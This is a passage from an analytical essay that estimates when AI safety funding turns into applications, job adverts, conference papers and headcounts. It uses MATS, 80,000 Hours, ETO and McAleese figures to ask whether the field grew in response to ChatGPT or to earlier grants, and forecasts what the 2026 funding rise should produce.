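Applications should change before grants do, but funders and training programmes publish few monthly figures. The Long-Term Future Fund's fourfold rise in applications came mostly before ChatGPT's release, which supports the view that earlier money drove the field's growth. Later figures are hard to interpret because programmes also changed how they recruited. MATS advertised its summer 2023 cohort more widely, including on a popular YouTube channel, although *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* reported no massive influx from this at the time.

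Application counts also grow faster than the field, so they can show when interest rose but not how much the field grew. *AI safety undervalues founders* reports that applications from would-be MATS mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications from fellows 1.8-fold, while the number of researchers in the field grew 1.25-fold. If those rates lasted for three years, mentor applications would rise almost elevenfold and fellow applications nearly sixfold, while the number of researchers would roughly double.

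Job adverts rose throughout 2023, as the reaction account predicts. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) gives an average of 63 AI-related adverts a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, when the number levelled off. The organisation had become better at finding jobs to list, which may explain some of the rise. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* uses a longer series from the same job board, but that series starts on 13 March 2023, the day before GPT-4's release. Without figures for 2022, these adverts can't show whether hiring was already rising before ChatGPT.

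### Papers

Safety research was growing long before ChatGPT. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, finds increasing growth since 2016. According to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024), ETO counted about 1,800 safety articles in 2017 and over 7,000 in 2022 in its first edition, a rise of 315%.

That figure is almost the same as the 312% that ETO later reported for 2018 to 2023. Moving the five-year window forward by one year drops 2018's growth and adds 2023's. If both editions cover the same papers, safety research must have grown about as fast in 2018 as in 2023, and the jump in 2023 was not unusual. But the editions probably cover different sets of papers, because extending the older figures at a steady growth rate gives about 33,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, while the newer edition has about 45,000.

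The counts of accepted papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* look more like a reaction.

| Year | Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | |
| 2022 | 48 | 55% |
| 2023 | 101 | 110% |
| 2024 | 370 | 266% |
| 2025 | 744 | 101% |

Authors submitted papers for ICLR 2023 in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The 2024 conferences were the first to receive all their submissions after the release, about 10 to 18 months later. Growth was fastest in 2024.

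New grants are unlikely to explain that growth. With an average lag of 1.8 years, only 46% of the eventual rise in output appears within 18 months of a jump in grant decisions. Even allowing for the conferences' own growth of 35% in 2024, funders would have had to increase their grant decisions nearly fivefold on the day of the release. Open Philanthropy, at least, did not do this. Researchers who already had salaries or studentships could have changed topic much sooner.

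The acknowledgements also suggest that most of the growth came from outside the groups that AI safety funders support. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The search missed some links, perhaps 10% of those to organisations, but far too few to change the pattern.

This is evidence against the strongest form of the reinforcement account, in which earlier grantees write most of the additional papers. A weaker form is still possible, since newcomers may have learned from methods, courses and papers that earlier grants paid for. The account fits policy work better. The Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, organised the widely reported 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Berger says many other grantees were ready for that year's debates because they had worked on the subject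 for years.

### Counting people

Stephen McAleese has published two estimates of how many people work full-time on AI safety. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* came out in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* updates it.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
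| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

For both estimates, McAleese listed organisations and judged how many people at each worked on safety, using team pages, LinkedIn and publications. The 2022 estimate also drew on conversations with staff and included a separate figure for people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers.

The estimated number of technical researchers grew about as fast after ChatGPT as before it. McAleese's 2022 model had the number growing by 28% a year and predicted 484 for 2025. The updated dataset has 604, about 25% more. That difference could be a reaction to ChatGPT, but it could also come from a longer list of organisations. The 2022 list had 20 technical organisations, while the 2025 list has 39 founded by 2022.

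Much of the non-technical growth may come from counting more kinds of work. The 2022 estimate covered research on governance and related subjects, while the newer one includes campaign groups and regulators. After discussion with readers, McAleese estimated that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, had about four people in 2022. The 2025 list counts 25 there, but the centre's work on AI safety is unlikely to have grown sixfold in three years.

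A more careful count can also raise an estimate when the field hasn't grown. The estimate in *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI* rose from 300 to 400 after its author spent about two days on it, compared with three or four hours on the earlier version.

Neither of McAleese's models could show an existing organisation hiring faster after November 2022. The 2022 model assumes that each organisation grew steadily from zero after its founding, and the 2025 model assumes that each was its current size in every year. In both models, only the founding of new organisations can change the growth rate.

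Organisations founded in 2023 or later employ 243 of the 604 technical workers in the recent total, or 40%. The UK's AI Security Institute employs 50 of the 243, and its funding came after GPT-4. But an organisation founded in 2023 wasn't necessarily a response to ChatGPT, since people can spend months planning an organisation before they launch it.

The historical figures are also affected by survivorship bias. The 2025 technical list includes only three organisations that have closed, all in 2024, and omits any that closed earlier. This makes the early field look too small and its growth too fast. Using each surviving organisation's 2025 size for earlier years has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is larger.

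Both lists probably miss many academics. In a 2024 comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese wrote that safety work in universities had probably grown faster than the newer organisations in the count. The conference papers written without money from the usual funders support this.

### Why regression rarely finds the lag

An analyst might hope to estimate the lag by comparing yearly funding with yearly papers. Economists do this with a distributed-lag model:

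papers this year = *a* + *b*₀ × funding this year + *b*₁ × funding last year + *b*₂ × funding two years ago + … + error

It resembles the weighted sum in the previous section, but here the analyst estimates the weights (the *b*s) from the data.

Estimates of the delay between grants and papers are unreliable when funding grows smoothly. Suppose the number of grants doubles every year, from 100 to 200 to 400, and the number of papers is always half the number of grants made that year. These numbers fit half a paper per grant in the same year, one paper per grant a year later, or two papers per grant two years later. All three fit perfectly, so no statistical method can distinguish them.

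Hall, Griliches and Hausman (1984) had the same difficulty with research spending and patents in *Is There a Lag?* They studied 642 American manufacturers in the 1970s, a far larger dataset than exists for AI safety. In one analysis of 346 firms, they estimated how a firm's patent applications in a given year depended on its research spending that year and in each of the previous seven.

| Year of spending | Estimated effect |
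|---|---|
| Same year | 0.34 |
| 1 year earlier | −0.30 |
| 2 years earlier | 0.09 |
| 3 years earlier | 0.02 |
| 4 years earlier | 0.24 |
| 5 years earlier | −0.01 |
| 6 years earlier | 0.10 |
| 7 years earlier | 0.10 |

These numbers imply that spending more on research reduces patents a year later, which makes no sense. But their sum, 0.57, barely changed when the model included fewer years. It means that firms that permanently spent 10% more on research applied for about 5.7% more patents. Each firm's budget changed so little from year to year that the researchers could estimate the total effect of spending but not its timing.

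Across Hall and colleagues' models, research spending was most clearly linked to patents in the same year. They suggest that when research succeeds, a firm may apply for a patent and also put more money into developing the product, which would raise patents and spending together. The same-year link therefore doesn't prove that research turns into patents within months.

AI safety funders and researchers follow the same news, so papers can appear soon after grants that didn't fund them. Suppose a new model comes out in January, researchers start studying it immediately, and a funder announces grants in July. If the researchers post their papers in September, the grants will seem to have produced papers in two months.

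The conference tally also covers only eight years, one of them incomplete. A model with a constant and four yearly effects has five unknowns, which leaves three spare observations to check the fit.

Abrupt changes in funding reveal more about the lag between funding and output than smooth growth does. When FTX collapsed, some Future Fund grantees lost money for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. Comparing their publications with those of similar grantees who had already received their money would probably reveal more about the lag than any regression on yearly totals.

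### Working backwards from papers to decisions

An analyst with an estimate of the lag distribution can try to reconstruct past funding decisions from the number of papers. This reverses the weighted sum that links decisions to papers, and it magnifies small errors.

In the earlier example, every grant leads to one paper, and 10%, 40%, 30% and 20% of the papers appear after zero, one, two and three years. If funders make 100 grants every year, 100 papers come out every year. If a database wrongly counts 110 papers in 2023, the analyst subtracts the 90 that came from older grants and attributes the other 20 to grants made in 2023. Only a tenth of those grants would have produced a paper by then, so the analyst wrongly concludes that funders made 200 grants that year.

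The 200 grants estimated for 2023 should produce 80 papers in 2024, and older grants another 50. But the database correctly counts only 100 papers for 2024, so that year's grants would have to account for −30 papers, which means −300 grants. A 10% error in the 2023 paper count has doubled the grant estimate for 2023 and made the one for 2024 impossible.

Analysts can prevent these swings by assuming that decisions changed smoothly. But if decisions jumped in November 2022, this assumption spreads the jump over the months before and after, so the reconstruction wrongly shows growth starting before ChatGPT's release. The method can roughly show how funding changed over several years, but not whether a change came before or after a particular month.

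### Anticipation and relabelling

People can react to an event before it happens if they expect it. According to Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Open Philanthropy has supported AI safety since 2015, and in 2016 it put the chance of AI transforming society within 20 years at 10% or more. It was therefore funding work years ahead of the advances it expected.

ChatGPT's release can't have caused a grant decision in April 2022, but earlier progress in AI might have. For example, a researcher might have applied for funding in 2021 after seeing GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Explaining the field's growth by earlier funding therefore conflicts with the claim that ChatGPT caused it, but not with the claim that AI progress did.

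A field can appear to grow when researchers relabel existing work. Suppose a lab has published ten papers a year on making image classifiers robust. If it starts to mention AI safety in half its abstracts, a count based on abstracts rises by five even though the research hasn't changed. The conference tally uses a language model to classify papers by title and abstract, so it could include some growth of this kind. Its second-largest category, with 457 papers, is alignment training, which developers also use to make chatbots more helpful, so some of the researchers counted there may have had little interest in safety.

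One way to check for relabelling is to take researchers whose first safety paper came out in 2023 and compare that paper with their work from 2021. If the methods and problems are much the same, the researchers probably changed the label more than the work. Nobody appears to have done this for a large sample.

### How to date a response

The best place to look for a response is the earliest stage that could have changed. For a researcher with a salary, this could be a forum post or a workshop paper. For someone who needs money, it is an application, and for an organisation it may be a job advert. These can change within weeks, so other causes have less time to interfere. Changes in conference papers appear so late that many causes could explain them.

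Monthly data are much better than yearly totals for dating the field's growth, as long as analysts compare each month with the same month in earlier years. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the total for 2022 combines eleven months before its release with only one month after it.

Contaldi (2026) shows that the date of a change in growth can be uncertain even with good monthly data. Contaldi had an AI agent analyse all submissions to arXiv from 2010 to 2026, allowing for seasonal patterns and the number of weekdays in each month. The agent tested every possible month for a change in the growth rate. When the model allowed one change after the pandemic, the best-fitting date was around the turn of 2022–23, close to ChatGPT's release. When it allowed two, which fitted better, the earlier change moved to mid-2022, before the release, and the later one fell between December 2025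 and February 2026.

The mid-2022 date coincides with the end of a post-pandemic slump in submissions, and Contaldi could not separate the two. The faster growth after mid-2022 came from computer science, where papers grew by 24% a year from 2022 to late 2025, against 8% in other fields. The second change, in the winter of 2025–26, came mainly from other fields, especially mathematics. These figures cover all research on arXiv, so growth in AI safety research may have changed at a different time.

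An estimated date should also come with a range of lags. Suppose monthly safety preprints first rise above their trend at the start of October 2023, and people notice a rise once a tenth of it has appeared. If all three lag distributions have the same shape, the date of the jump in decisions then depends on the length of the lag.

| Average lag | Time until a tenth of the rise appears | Date of the jump in decisions |
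|---|---|---|
| 0.6 years | Under 3 months | July 2023 |
| 1.8 years | 8 months | February 2023 |
| 3 years | 13 months | August 2022 |

Two of the dates fall after ChatGPT's release and one before it, so the preprints alone don't show whether the decisions were a reaction to it. A reaction would be much more likely if applications had also jumped in January 2023.

### What the 2026 surge should produce

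Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety are expected to rise from $351 million in 2025 to $1 billion or more in 2026. This is a large, abrupt change with a known date, which makes it a better test of the lag than the growth around 2023. The table shows when research from the 2026 commitments would appear if funding decisions were spread evenly over the year.

| Average lag | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Later |
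|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 years | 43% | 53% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.8 years | 8% | 38% | 33% | 15% | 7% |
| 3 years | 2% | 17% | 26% | 22% | 32% |

If commitments then stay at $1 billion a year, the output they fund would grow fastest in 2026 under the shortest lag and in 2027 under the other two. Under the three-year lag, it would still grow by more than half in 2028.

For a given lag, the real dates will probably be later than the table implies. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, which leaves little time for results that year. With an average lag of 1.8 years, a grant approved on 1 September would produce about 2% of its output by the end of December. Many of the grants also pay for several years of work, and new organisations will have to compete for the same few experienced supervisors. AI tools could bring the dates forward by speeding up research.

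Job adverts should rise first, in late 2026 and early 2027. If they don't, either grantees are filling posts without advertising or they can't spend the money until they have people to manage new staff. Assuming the 1.8-year lag holds, most of the additional preprints would follow in 2027 and 2028, and conference papers about seven months after the preprints.

Preprint counts will be harder to compare with earlier years. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each submitter only two new papers a month, after AI tools contributed to a surge in submissions. By September, the number of mathematics papers had doubled in a year. Computer science papers were only about 5% above trend, so the surge may not have inflated safety counts much. The limit could still delay papers from prolific groups or push them elsewhere.

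Counting papers that acknowledge Coefficient Giving would separate its grantees' output from the general rise, although some of those papers would have been published without its money. Broader counts will take longer. The ETO update published in 2026 stops at 2024, and on that schedule its first figures for 2027 would appear in 2029.
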